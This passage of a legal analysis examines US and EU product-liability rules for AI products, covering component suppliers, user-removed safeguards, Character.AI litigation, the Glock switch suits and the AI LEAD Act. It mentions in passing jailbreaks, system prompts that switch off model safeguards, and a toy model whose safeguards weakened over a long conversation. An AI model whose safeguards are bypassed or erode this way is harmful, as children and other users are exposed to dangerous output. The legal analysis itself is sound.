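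The standard summary of those rules is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, writes Restatements to set out what courts generally do. They become law in a state only if its courts or legislature adopt them. Section 5 makes a supplier liable for harm from a finished product in either of two situations:

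1. The component is defective in itself, and the defect causes the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 after finding that every court to consider the underlying doctrine had accepted it. Davis, a factory worker, lost half his thumb and three fingers when a colleague restarted a press while Davis was clearing scrap from it. Komatsu had fitted the press with a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when something interrupts it. But the factory's layout put a robot inside the beam, so the line could run only with the curtain off. Davis's own expert criticised the line as a whole, not the press.

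The maker of an AI product can similarly switch off a model's safeguards with one line in a system prompt, as Zhang and colleagues confirmed. The model provider could then argue, as Komatsu successfully did in the trial court, that the part was safe when it left the supplier.

Under the official comments on section 5, a supplier substantially participates if it designs a component specially for the product, helps change the product to fit the component, or plays a large part in choosing which component to use. Making a part to the buyer's specifications is not enough, and neither is technical advice by itself. Courts limit liability this way because suppliers would otherwise need experts in every customer's business to check every customer's design.

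A supplier's duty to warn is likewise generally limited to the risks of its own component, according to Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn*. In a Texas case described by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, the trial court found that Fuji, which had made only a generator's engine, owed no duty to the people whose deaths led to the lawsuit.

### Valves, pumps and asbestos

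In two asbestos cases, courts considered whether a manufacturer is liable for dangerous materials that other companies made. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of an American aircraft carrier in the 1960s and died of an asbestos-related cancer about 40 years later. His family sued Crane, which had made valves for the ship, and Warren, which had made pumps. Other companies had supplied the insulation and replacement seals that released the asbestos he breathed, but the family argued that Crane and Warren could have foreseen the use of those materials.

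In *O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim against a manufacturer for harm caused by another company's product. It held that a manufacturer is liable for such harm only if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or if it participated substantially in creating the harmful combination. The court held that foreseeing the harm is not enough. It distinguished an earlier case about power tools whose only purpose was to grind metal, which inevitably produced toxic dust. It cautioned that a broader rule could require match manufacturers to warn about dynamite.

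*O'Neil* is of limited help to model providers, because Crane's valves released no asbestos, while a talking toy's harmful words come from the model itself. Providers have a better argument from another part of the decision, which held that a valve was not defective merely because customers could use it with asbestos. Like the valve, a model has many safe uses, and its provider may have had no say in its use in the toy.

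The equipment in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) needed asbestos to work properly, which nobody had shown in *O'Neil*. The manufacturers had delivered much of it without asbestos, and the Navy added the material later. Two veterans developed cancer. By six votes to three, the court held that a manufacturer has a duty to warn when:

1. its product requires the incorporation of a part;
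2. it knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses; and
3. it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

The decision applies only to maritime law, though other courts may find its reasoning persuasive. The justices thought the maker of the finished product was often better placed to warn of its dangers, because a parts maker may know only that its part could go into many products.

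By the same reasoning, the main duty to warn about a talking toy belongs to the toymaker. Suppose a company sells a bear with only a microphone and speaker, and parents connect a model of their choice. The bear is useless without a model, so under the *DeVries* rule the company could not escape the duty merely because it didn't supply the model. The family would still have to show that the company had reason to know the combination was likely to be dangerous. That has become easier to show since tests of Kumma and other toys were published.

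### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent about ten months using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to AI characters. He became deeply attached to a character based on *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

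Character.AI offered entertainment, but some of its characters presented themselves as psychologists or therapists, and Sewell had talked to one described as a licensed therapist. The case was therefore partly about out-of-scope behaviour.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts the claimant alleges are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. In May 2025 the court let most of the claims proceed but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

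Courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products. The judge held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to block indecent content. It was not a product for claims about the ideas expressed in it. If a toy told a child where to find knives, a lawyer following this ruling would therefore base the claim on the missing filter rather than on the toy's words. The distinction is fine, since the missing filter matters only because of what the toy said.

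The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' words. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech.

In her failure-to-warn claim, Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The judge accepted this, but noted that under Florida law a claimant who did not read a product's warning cannot blame the injury on a failure to warn. A printed warning can therefore protect a seller even if most buyers ignore it.

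### The claim against Google

Google did not sell the app. Garcia alleged that the model behind it was first built at Google, where both founders had worked, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology. She also alleged that the app could not have existed without the specialised processors Google supplied through its cloud service. The judge said that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. Because Garcia had alleged more than that, the judge let her proceed against Google under section 5.

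The judge read "substantial participation" generously. Under the comments on section 5, technical services are not enough by themselves, and renting out processors looks like a technical service. The judge also cited a case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker and still had not participated substantially. If cloud computing were enough, the largest cloud companies could be liable for thousands of their customers' products. The judge relied on allegations that Google was closely involved, which a trial would have tested.

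Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Google's researchers had studied the dangers of LaMDA, the model she said Character.AI was built on. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist group by offering it the same service as everyone else. The judge in Garcia's case contrasted those services with Google's, which were allegedly tailored to Character Technologies. A provider that sells access to its model to anyone is closer to Twitter's position.

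In January 2026 the two companies and both founders agreed to settle Garcia's case before trial, and the defendants also settled four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen it. Dawn reported that the terms were not public.

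The case therefore establishes little about component suppliers. Garcia's allegations about Google remain unproven, and Google said it had not designed the app "or any component part of it", according to Futurism. One trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeal court reviewed this one.

Google's relationship with Character AI was also unusual, since most model providers have never met the people who build on their models. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that Google later licensed the app's technology and hired back key engineers.

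### A toymaker that only rents access

Suppose a toymaker pays for online access to a model, writes a system prompt and sells a talking bear. The model's provider has published technical instructions and a usage policy but has never seen the toy. The bear explains to a four-year-old how to light a match, and the child is burned.

The family would almost certainly fail to show substantial participation. The provider did not design the model for the bear or help the toymaker choose it, and its general instructions are technical advice at most. The answer would be less certain if the toymaker had uploaded children's stories and used the provider's automatic fine-tuning service, because the provider's computers would then have made a component specially for this toy. But the provider would probably still win, because the computers would have followed the toymaker's specifications and no employee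 of the provider would have made any decision about the bear.

The family would have to argue instead that the model was defective in itself. The provider could first object that online access to a model is a service and that section 5 covers only components of products. The ruling in *Garcia* offers limited guidance because the judge analysed whether the app was a product, not whether a model supplied over the internet is one.

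### Defective or merely versatile

A provider would say there is nothing wrong with a model that can explain how to light a match, since an adult on a camping trip may need to know. Under the comments on section 5, a basic material such as sand or kerosene cannot be defectively designed, and whoever made the finished product is responsible for a bad decision about how to use it. Otherwise, the supplier of a material with thousands of uses would have to investigate and warn about each one, which could cost more than the material is worth. A provider could make the same argument about a general-purpose model, which has more uses than kerosene.

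But even a raw material can be defective. Fischer (2002) gives the example of coffee beans contaminated with arsenic, whose supplier would be liable for the poisoning, though Fischer also finds that court decisions on components often appear contradictory. Kerosene is dangerous because it burns, which is also why it is useful, but arsenic serves no purpose in coffee. The instructions for lighting a match are more like the kerosene, because the ability to give them is valuable elsewhere. Kumma's drift into explicit sexual talk over a long conversation is closer to the arsenic, because OpenAI had trained its model to keep its safeguards and they weakened anyway.

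The comparison with raw materials also fails because a provider has much control over how its model behaves. A refinery cannot make kerosene that won't burn near children, but a provider can train a model to be more careful when the toy maker says that the user is a child. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can also improve it after the toy is sold. A family that sues could argue that a child-safe version of the model was the feasible safer design that many American courts require plaintiffs to show.

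The provider could reply that making every copy equally cautious would spoil the model for adults. This is a good answer to a demand for a single model that is safe for everyone, but a weaker one if the demand is for a separate children's version. The provider's best defence against that second demand may be that the toymaker knew who would use the toy and so could have added its own filter more cheaply.

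A claimant might also use a provider's published standards against it. In American law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable even if it took every possible care. GPT-4o often violated OpenAI's Model Spec in Guo and Wolfe's tests, so a claimant could call each violation a departure from the design. But this argument probably fails. A manufacturing defect usually means that one item was made incorrectly, such as a cracked bottle, whereas every GPT-4o customer used the same model. Accepting the argument would also punish companies for publishing ambitious standards.

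The argument that a model is defective is therefore strongest when the model fails at something its provider trained it to do, and weakest when the model gives an accurate answer that is dangerous only because the listener is a child.

### A provider that helps to tune the toy

Now suppose the provider's engineers recommended the model, fine-tuned it on conversations with children, and advised the toymaker on when to clear the bear's memory. They would have helped to choose a component and designed it specially for the toy, both of which the comments on section 5 list as examples of substantial participation. The family would then have to show that the way the model was built into the bear made the bear defective, and that this caused the burn, but not that the original model was defective.

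The California Supreme Court discussed a similar case, *DeLeon v. Commercial Manufacturing & Supply Co.* (1983), in *O'Neil*. A manufacturer had built a bin for a particular spot in a factory, and a worker cleaning it caught her arm in a rotating shaft overhead. The designer had visited the site but never noticed the shaft. An appeal court said the manufacturer's responsibility was a question for trial. An AI company would be in much the same position if its engineers tuned the bear but tested it only in five-minute conversations, and the bear failed after an hour.

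The provider could still defend itself if the toymaker had ignored its advice. If the provider's engineers had told the toymaker to clear the bear's memory every ten minutes, and the toymaker had stopped doing so to make the bear more entertaining, that decision might be the real cause of the defect.

Under these rules, a provider that helps a toymaker build a safer bear takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by selling access without asking questions. Asking new developers what they plan to build, as Anthropic did with PIRG's researchers, is not substantial participation, but the answer gives the provider knowledge that a claimant could use to argue negligence. Providers still have some reason to help, because they can charge for it and a scandal about a toy can damage their own reputations.

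### California's AB 316 and the federal proposals

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system it developed, modified or used cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to the model provider, the toymaker and a shop that uses a chatbot.

The law does not make any of them automatically liable. The claimant must still prove a defect, negligence or some other ground for the claim. A defendant can still present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly to blame. For example, a toymaker could argue that the model's provider was at fault, but not that the toy bear itself was.

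AB 316 may change few outcomes, because courts already had little sympathy for the defence it forbids. The tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected Air Canada's position without such a law. Cases will be harder when a company says that nobody could have predicted what its model did. This resembles the forbidden defence, but the law expressly allows evidence about foreseeability, so judges will have to distinguish the two.

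Congress has considered proposals that would move liability in opposite directions. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models for misuse of those models. The AI LEAD Act, another Senate proposal, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems.

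By contrast, the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they publish information about their models. This would give them a strong reason to disclose what they know about a model's limits. The protection would apply when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses the AI to serve a client, and it would not cover a developer that acted recklessly. It would not help the supplier of a model for a talking bear, because no trained professional stands between the model and the person who might be harmed.

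### Contracts and insurance

Whatever a court decides, contracts may move the loss to another company. Model providers' standard business terms often require the product maker to indemnify them, which means covering their losses from claims about its product. Several providers promise in return to defend business customers against copyright claims, but this does not help a toymaker whose toy has injured a child.

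The terms also commonly cap what the provider must pay the maker, often at the fees for the previous 12 months. Suppose a jury awards the burned child $3 million, and the toymaker has paid the provider $40,000 in the past year. If the provider has to pay the child, it can ask the toymaker for reimbursement. If the toymaker has to pay and believes the model was at fault, it may recover only $40,000 from the provider. Both clauses shift losses towards the toymaker, which is usually the smaller company. Neither clause binds the family, but the toymaker may not have enough money to pay them.

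Insurance would normally solve that problem, since a general liability policy usually covers injuries from a company's products. But in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. A toymaker whose insurer adopts one may not be covered for harm caused by what its bear says, and may not find out until someone makes a claim. Some insurers sell separate policies for AI failures. A model provider could require its customers to buy one, which would protect the family as well as the provider.

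An exclusion makes sense for insurers because they set prices from past losses, and they have few for talking toys. One fault in a popular model could also produce claims against hundreds of product makers at once.

### When the product maker cannot pay

If the toymaker goes bankrupt, how much the family can collect depends partly on state law. Suppose the jury puts 70% of the blame on the toymaker and 30% on the provider. Some states let the family collect the full $3 million from either company. The provider would then pay all of it, and its indemnity from the bankrupt toymaker would be worth little. Other states, including Florida in most cases, make each defendant pay only its own share. There the family would receive $900,000 from the provider and could lose most of the other $2.1 million.

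Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company told the court it could not support the business in its present form because of high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. Costs were probably the larger problem, since the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

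Character.AI owed more than $50 million when it filed for bankruptcy and planned an auction starting from a $20 million bid by Disney, Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports. The bid was for a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. People with injury claims are usually unsecured creditors, who are paid only after lenders that hold security over the company's assets. A bankruptcy filing also automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. The January settlements were confidential, so the public does not know whether the families had already received their money.

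The company still faces some pressure in bankruptcy. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address unresolved safety and privacy problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They did not formally object but reserved the right to do so. Their intervention could make the app safer for future users, but it would not compensate people the app has already harmed.

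In asbestos litigation, injured sailors sued the makers of pumps and valves because Johns Manville and other large asbestos suppliers had gone bankrupt and the Navy was immune from such claims. People injured by AI products may likewise sue model providers when a product maker becomes insolvent, and courts will then have to decide how far section 5 allows those claims.

Character.AI's history suggests that people harmed by a product may not always find a solvent model provider closely connected to it. To save money, the company stopped developing its own models and began adapting open-weight ones. Someone harmed by the newer version could not simply repeat Garcia's argument that the model came from Google. They would have to sue the developer of the open-weight model. That developer may have had no contract with Character.AI, received no money from it and never known that the company was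 using its model.

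## When the user or buyer removes a product's restriction

Komatsu's press injured a worker at a factory that was running it with the safety beam off. American courts have heard many similar claims about finished machines whose buyers had disabled a guard. In two New York cases, both brought by 17-year-olds new to their jobs, the result depended on whether the worker challenged the machine's design or the lack of a warning.

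### A hole in a safety gate

In 1965 Reed-Prentice sold a plastic-moulding machine to Plastic Jewel Parts, which made beads. A metal gate with a Plexiglas window covered the moulds, and electrical switches kept the machine from running while the gate was open. Plastic Jewel wanted to mould its beads onto a continuous nylon cord. The cord could not pass through the closed gate, so the company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the window. In October 1971 the hand of Gerald Robinson, who had worked there for three weeks, went through the hole and was caught between the moulds.

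In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, threw out the claim against Reed-Prentice, which a jury had found 40% liable, with Plastic Jewel liable for the rest. Chief Judge Cooke's opinion holds that a manufacturer must make a product that is safe when it is sold, but is not liable if someone later alters the product substantially and the alteration causes the injury. Manufacturers must allow for some unintended uses. For example, people will use a screwdriver to prise the lid off a can, so its maker must give it a strong enough shank. But a manufacturer is not responsible once a buyer deliberately bypasses a built-in safety feature, even if the bypass was foreseeable.

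The rule was harsh on Robinson because Reed-Prentice knew about the holes. Its representatives had seen identical machines with cut gates at the factory, and it had written to Plastic Jewel to complain about the practice and refuse any change to the gate. Judge Fuchsberg, who dissented, pointed out that the machine could not make the customer's product unless someone cut the gate. Either of two safer designs would have added $500 or less to the $28,000 price. Fuchsberg would have held Reed-Prentice liable for supplying a machine to a buyer it knew would misuse it, and for not warning the workers. The decision left Robinson with no one to sue, because workers' compensation law barred him from suing his employer.

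A model provider would be in Reed-Prentice's position if a toymaker's system prompt switched off the model's safeguards. Under *Robinson*, the provider could argue that it was not responsible for the resulting harm, even if it had expected some customers to write such prompts. Fuchsberg's dissent supports a counterargument when the provider knows what a particular customer is doing. If OpenAI had kept supplying FoloToy after PIRG's report on Kumma, an injured child's family could have argued that OpenAI knew how its customer was using the model.

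New York's courts have since limited the defence. In 2014 the Court of Appeals allowed a design claim over a post hole digger to continue even though the owner had removed its plastic safety shield, which years of use had damaged beyond repair. The shield itself might also have been badly designed. The courts also make an exception when a maker purposely lets people use a product without its safety feature. FoloToy gave Kumma's owners a menu of models, so it could hardly have called their choice of a less cautious one an unauthorised alteration.

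### A warning on a meat grinder

Luis Liriano lost his hand and lower forearm in a commercial meat grinder in 1993. Hobart, the manufacturer, had sold the grinder in or before 1961 with a guard attached, and Liriano's employer, the grocery store Super Associated, had removed it. Liriano had been in the job for a week and had received no instructions. According to Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, the grinder had no label warning against using it without the guard. Hobart began putting that warning on new grinders in 1962, and it later learned that some buyers were forcing the guards off.

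The trial judge dismissed the claims about the grinder's design but let the jury consider the missing warning. The jury held Hobart 5% responsible and the store 95%, and a second jury then put a third of the responsibility on Liriano. Hobart argued on appeal that an alteration that defeats a design claim should also defeat a warning claim.

In 1998 the New York Court of Appeals disagreed. It reasoned that a manufacturer cannot design a machine to withstand every later alteration, but can often warn people about foreseeable ones at little cost. The state's Appellate Division had ruled the same way in another meat-grinder case, *Darsan v. Guncalito Corp* (1989), dismissing the design claim but keeping the claim about warnings.

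A federal appeals court then had to decide whether the obvious danger of a meat grinder made a warning unnecessary. The court reasoned that a sign warning of a steep hill doesn't help drivers who can already see the hill, but a sign directing them to a flatter road does. Likewise, a worker may know that a grinder can take off a hand but not that it should have a guard. The court also let the jury infer that a label would have prevented the accident, unless Hobart produced evidence to the contrary.

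Bowbeer, a lawyer for the manufacturer 3M, and Killoran object to that inference because Liriano could not read English and an earlier label telling users to keep their fingers out of the grinder had already come off. This is a strong objection to the claim that Liriano himself would have followed a label, but a colleague might have read the label and refused to let a new worker use the machine without its guard.

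Under *Liriano*, a company that cannot stop people from getting around a restriction may still have to warn them of the danger of doing so. The maker of a recipe app that knows its users ask about medicine could be liable for not warning them, even if a court accepted that it could not have blocked every such question. Like the second road sign, the warning should also point to a safer alternative. "Nobody has checked this app's medical answers, so ask a pharmacist" does this, while the name of the model identifies neither the danger nor an alternative. An app's maker can show a new notice to every user the same day, whereas Hobart would have had to trace a grinder it sold more than 30 years before the accident.

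The duty has limits. New York courts do not require a warning that would have added nothing to the user's understanding of the danger.

### Pistols that a small part converts

In the lawsuits over Glock pistols, the plaintiffs argue that a product can be defective because it is too easy to alter. A "Glock switch" is a small part, made by others, that turns one of the company's semi-automatic pistols into a machine gun. The Superior Court of New Jersey's *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) recounts the state's allegations that a switch costs less than $20, takes minutes to install and lets the pistol fire up to 1,200 rounds a minute. The state says the switch works because the trigger bar can be reached from outside the gun. It also says Glock has known about the problem for years and has shown in Europe that it can make conversion harder.

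On this theory, the pistol is defective when it leaves the factory, before anyone has fitted a switch. Glock replies that its pistols are safe as sold and that criminals create the danger by adding an illegal part.

Glock also has a defence that manufacturers outside the gun industry lack. The federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act blocks most lawsuits against licensed gun makers and sellers over other people's criminal use of their guns. Of the Act's six exceptions, the one for defective design is narrow because it treats a criminal shooting as the sole cause of the injury. Plaintiffs have had more success with the exception for companies that knowingly break a law on the sale or marketing of guns and so cause the harm.

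The Minnesota District Court's *Order Denying Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (2025) held that the state's consumer protection laws count for this purpose. Minnesota alleged that Glock had advertised automatic fire as "fun" and its pistols as easy to customise, without mentioning that converting one to fire automatically is illegal. Because one claim fell within the exception, the judge let the whole case proceed, including claims for defective design and failure to warn. Here too, a company's silence helped expose it to a design claim, but only because its advertising made the omission misleading.

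The New Jersey judge also refused to dismiss that state's case. An Illinois judge had already let a lawsuit by the city of Chicago continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Glock Inc. Must Face Chicago Lawsuit Over Pistol ‘Switches’* (2025). A Baltimore court did the same in March 2026, the fifth such ruling according to *In Major Victory for Public Safety* (2026) by Everytown Law, which represents the plaintiffs in that case. The judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so these rulings do not establish that Glock's design is defective. Minnesota's case was still pending in mid-November, according to O'Neal's *1,000 ‘Glock switch’ machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co* (2026). Delaware filed its own lawsuit in October, according to Seagraves's *Delaware attorney general files lawsuit against Glock over converted handguns* (2026).

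The rulings differ from *Robinson* on foreseeability. In New Jersey, misuse defeats a design claim unless it was "objectively foreseeable", and in Minnesota a foreseeable crime by someone else does not break the link between a company's carelessness and the injury. If users can easily get around a product's restrictions, its maker may therefore be safer in New York than in either of those states. Even in those states, knowing about misuse is not enough for every kind of claim. In Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers, the US Supreme Court held in 2025 that a merchant does not aid and abet crimes merely by knowing that some customers will misuse its goods.

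### California's law on convertible pistols

California has turned the design theory into a rule about sales. Governor Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1127 in October 2025, according to CC News' *Governor Newsom Signs Law Banning Glock Pistols in California* (2025). Since 1 July 2026 it has barred licensed dealers from selling most "machinegun-convertible" pistols. These are semi-automatic pistols with a cross-shaped ("cruciform") trigger bar that a switch can exploit, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 1127*. The bill also added measures against converters to the "reasonable controls" that gun companies must have, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025). People can keep pistols they already own and sell them privately, according to FOX LA's *California bans Glock-style handguns from commercial sale*.

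Similar laws elsewhere face legal challenges. Gun groups sued in August 2026 over a law New York had passed in May (Vielkind, 2026, *Gun groups sue over NY law*). A federal judge temporarily blocked Connecticut's ban in October (Dwyer, 2026, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*), and Glock sued Maryland over its ban in November (Knighton, 2026, *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*).

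A gun dealer can check the shape of a trigger bar before selling a pistol, but an AI product has no such part to inspect. A comparable law for AI products would need a test, perhaps one that requires the product to refuse a minimum share of disguised off-topic requests. The product's maker would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

### Whether typing a sentence alters a product

When Plastic Jewel cut a hole in the gate, it changed the machine for everyone who used it afterwards. A sentence typed into a chatbot is hard to call a modification, because it normally affects only that conversation and leaves the model, the system prompt and the filters unchanged for the next user. Players had to install a program to unlock the hidden scene in *San Andreas*, and Dezendorf built new software to use Chipotle's chatbot as a coding tool. Both are closer to what Plastic Jewel did.

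Products with a memory are an exception. Suppose a father tells a talking bear to stop being so cautious, and the bear stores the instruction. The next day, his daughter plays with a bear that is less cautious than the one he bought. If it tells her how to light a match, the manufacturer could argue that the father altered the product. The family could reply that a children's toy should not accept such an instruction, and that the manufacturer chose to let the bear store it.

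A typed request could still be misuse if it asks for something the seller did not intend. But a seller that gives the public an open text box should expect people to type all sorts of requests, just as a screwdriver manufacturer should expect customers to open cans with its product.

*Robinson* also concerned a buyer who *consciously* bypassed a safety feature. Plastic Jewel could see the gate it cut, but users usually cannot see a system prompt. A person who asks a recipe app about headaches may not know that its maker tried to prevent such questions. If the app refuses and the person rewords the question until it answers, they know about the restriction. The number of refusals a user has worked around may therefore be better evidence of misuse than the subject of the question.

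### A shopper, a determined user and a child

A customer might ask a clothing shop's chatbot for a short program, run it and lose all the files on a computer. The customer would have removed no guard, and after so many news stories about such requests, the shop could not easily call this one unforeseeable. The shop would still probably win, because it is hard to argue that relying on a clothing shop for software was reasonable, and product liability law generally does not cover purely financial losses. If the claim succeeded, the court could reduce the damages for the customer's own carelessness, as happened to Liriano. The outcome would be difficult to predict because courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether similar conduct was foreseeable, according to In Compliance Magazine.

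Suppose a man tries published jailbreaks on a recipe app until it explains how to make an explosive, and then injures himself. He resembles Plastic Jewel much more closely, because he knew about the restriction and worked to defeat it. He also knew that explosives are dangerous, so a warning would not have given him new information. He would almost certainly lose a lawsuit in New York.

In a state where liability depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable, his lawyer could use the argument made against Glock and say that the app was too easy to jailbreak. The best evidence would be that a safer design existed. In Lei and colleagues' test, the best model refused nearly all disguised off-topic questions and the worst refused hardly any, so the maker's choice of model could matter a great deal. But no maker can block every jailbreak, so a rule that treated each successful one as a defect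 would make the maker pay for almost any injury. A more workable rule would require products to withstand easy, well-known methods, but not a new one that took an expert a month to find. Even then, a jury would probably put most of the blame on the man.

A child who talks to a toy bear about a cartoon and ends up asking where the matches are is using the toy normally, because children often change the subject and the bear is advertised for conversation. If the bear's safeguards weaken over an hour of talking, they have failed without anyone bypassing or removing them. *Robinson* would give the toymaker no defence, because the fault was present when the toy was sold.

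A warning could help in the child's case only if it reached a parent. Telling parents that the toy uses AI would alert them to a danger without telling them how to reduce it. Telling them to restart the toy every ten minutes would give them a way to reduce it, provided the toymaker had checked that restarting worked. A parent who ignored that advice might share the blame, but a toymaker that knew restarting worked could have made the toy restart automatically.

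### What the AI LEAD Act would change

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill introduced by U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people harmed by AI systems sue developers under federal law. It defines a developer broadly enough to include both the model provider and the company that designs a toy around the model. A developer would be liable for a careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous even when someone misuses it in a foreseeable way.

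The bill uses "deployer" in an unusually wide sense that includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. A deployer would be liable as if it were a developer in two situations:

1. It makes a "substantial modification", which is a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function, design or intended use that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.
2. It intentionally misuses the system contrary to its intended use, and the misuse causes the harm.

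A substantial modification would protect the developer only from strict liability, which applies however careful the developer was, and only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm. An injured person could still claim that the developer designed the system carelessly. The definition also reverses *Robinson* on foreseeable changes. Reed-Prentice escaped liability for a hole it knew about, but under the bill a change that the developer should have anticipated is not a substantial modification. Researchers have published so many ways of getting around a model's restrictions that developers could rarely say they had not anticipated the common ones.

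The shopper who wanted code might count as intentionally misusing the chatbot. This would matter only if the program harmed someone else, for example by exposing the data of the shopper's customers. The man who made an explosive would be liable to anyone he injured, but the app's maker could also be liable if his method was foreseeable. The child probably would not be liable, because wandering off the subject is not intentional misuse. The bill would also help the child's family with a failure-to-warn claim. Developers need not warn about an obvious risk, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18.

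Under the bill, a shop that only ran a chatbot it had bought could ask to be dropped from the case if the developer was a party and could pay. The shop would lose that protection if it had modified or misused the chatbot. The bill would also make a contract term unenforceable if it unreasonably limits a developer's liability, which might include the caps in model providers' standard terms.

The legislation tracker Modern Action lists the bill's latest action as referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and another tracker, PolicyRisk, lists it only as introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

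### The person who never saw a warning

Neither Robinson nor Liriano had removed the guard that would have protected him. AI products can also injure people who never used them or saw their notices, such as a dinner guest who takes the wrong dose of a painkiller because the host relied on a recipe app's answer.

The guest can still sue over a missing warning. The New York Appellate Division said in *Gian v. Cincinnati Inc* (2005) that a manufacturer's duty to warn extends to people whom the lack of a warning exposes to a foreseeable risk. The difficulty is proving causation, because the guest would have to show that a warning would have changed what the host did. That is plausible if the host asked an innocent question and trusted the answer, but not if the person hurt was a neighbour of the man who spent an evening jailbreaking his recipe app, since that man would have ignored any warning.

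The neighbour would therefore need a claim about the app's design. In New York, *Robinson* might block it, even though the neighbour did nothing wrong. Minnesota's courts require manufacturers to take reasonable care for anyone likely to be exposed to the danger, which lets the state sue over bystanders shot with converted pistols. The AI LEAD Act would also allow claims from people who never bought the product. In any state, the neighbour could also sue the man himself, but he may have no money and his home insurance may not cover a deliberate act.

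A good warning can leave the guest worse off. If the app told the host not to rely on it for doses and the host passed one on anyway, the maker could say it had done what the law required, and the guest might then have a claim only against the host. But under the comments to section 2 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a warning does not excuse a company from adopting a reasonable safer design that would remove the danger. The guest's lawyer should therefore ask why a recipe app answered questions about painkillers and whether a simple filter would have blocked those answers.

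## European rules on intended purpose and defective products

If the dinner guest in the recipe app example were injured in the European Union, two laws would matter most. The AI Act sets duties for companies that sell or use AI products, and its strictest duties mostly depend on the purpose the seller states. The Product Liability Directive governs who pays after an injury, and it treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A recipe app can therefore be defective even if the AI Act's strictest duties do not apply to it.

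### How the AI Act defines a purpose

The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of an online edition of the Act, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as set out in the instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Typing a question about headaches into a recipe app fits the second definition well.

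A general-purpose AI system is one that runs on a general-purpose model and "has the capability to serve a variety of purposes". The definition depends on what the system can do, not on what its seller advertises. Read literally, it covers many single-purpose products, including most of the marketplace apps that Zhang and colleagues tested. The classification alone has few consequences, because the heavy duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems.

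A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first applies to regulated products that need an independent check before sale, such as some lifts or medical devices, when the system is the product itself or a safety component of it. The second applies when the provider intends the system for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. Cooking and shopping are not on the list. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

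Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse. The maker of a recipe app has no such duty, even though it can easily foresee that users will ask about headaches.

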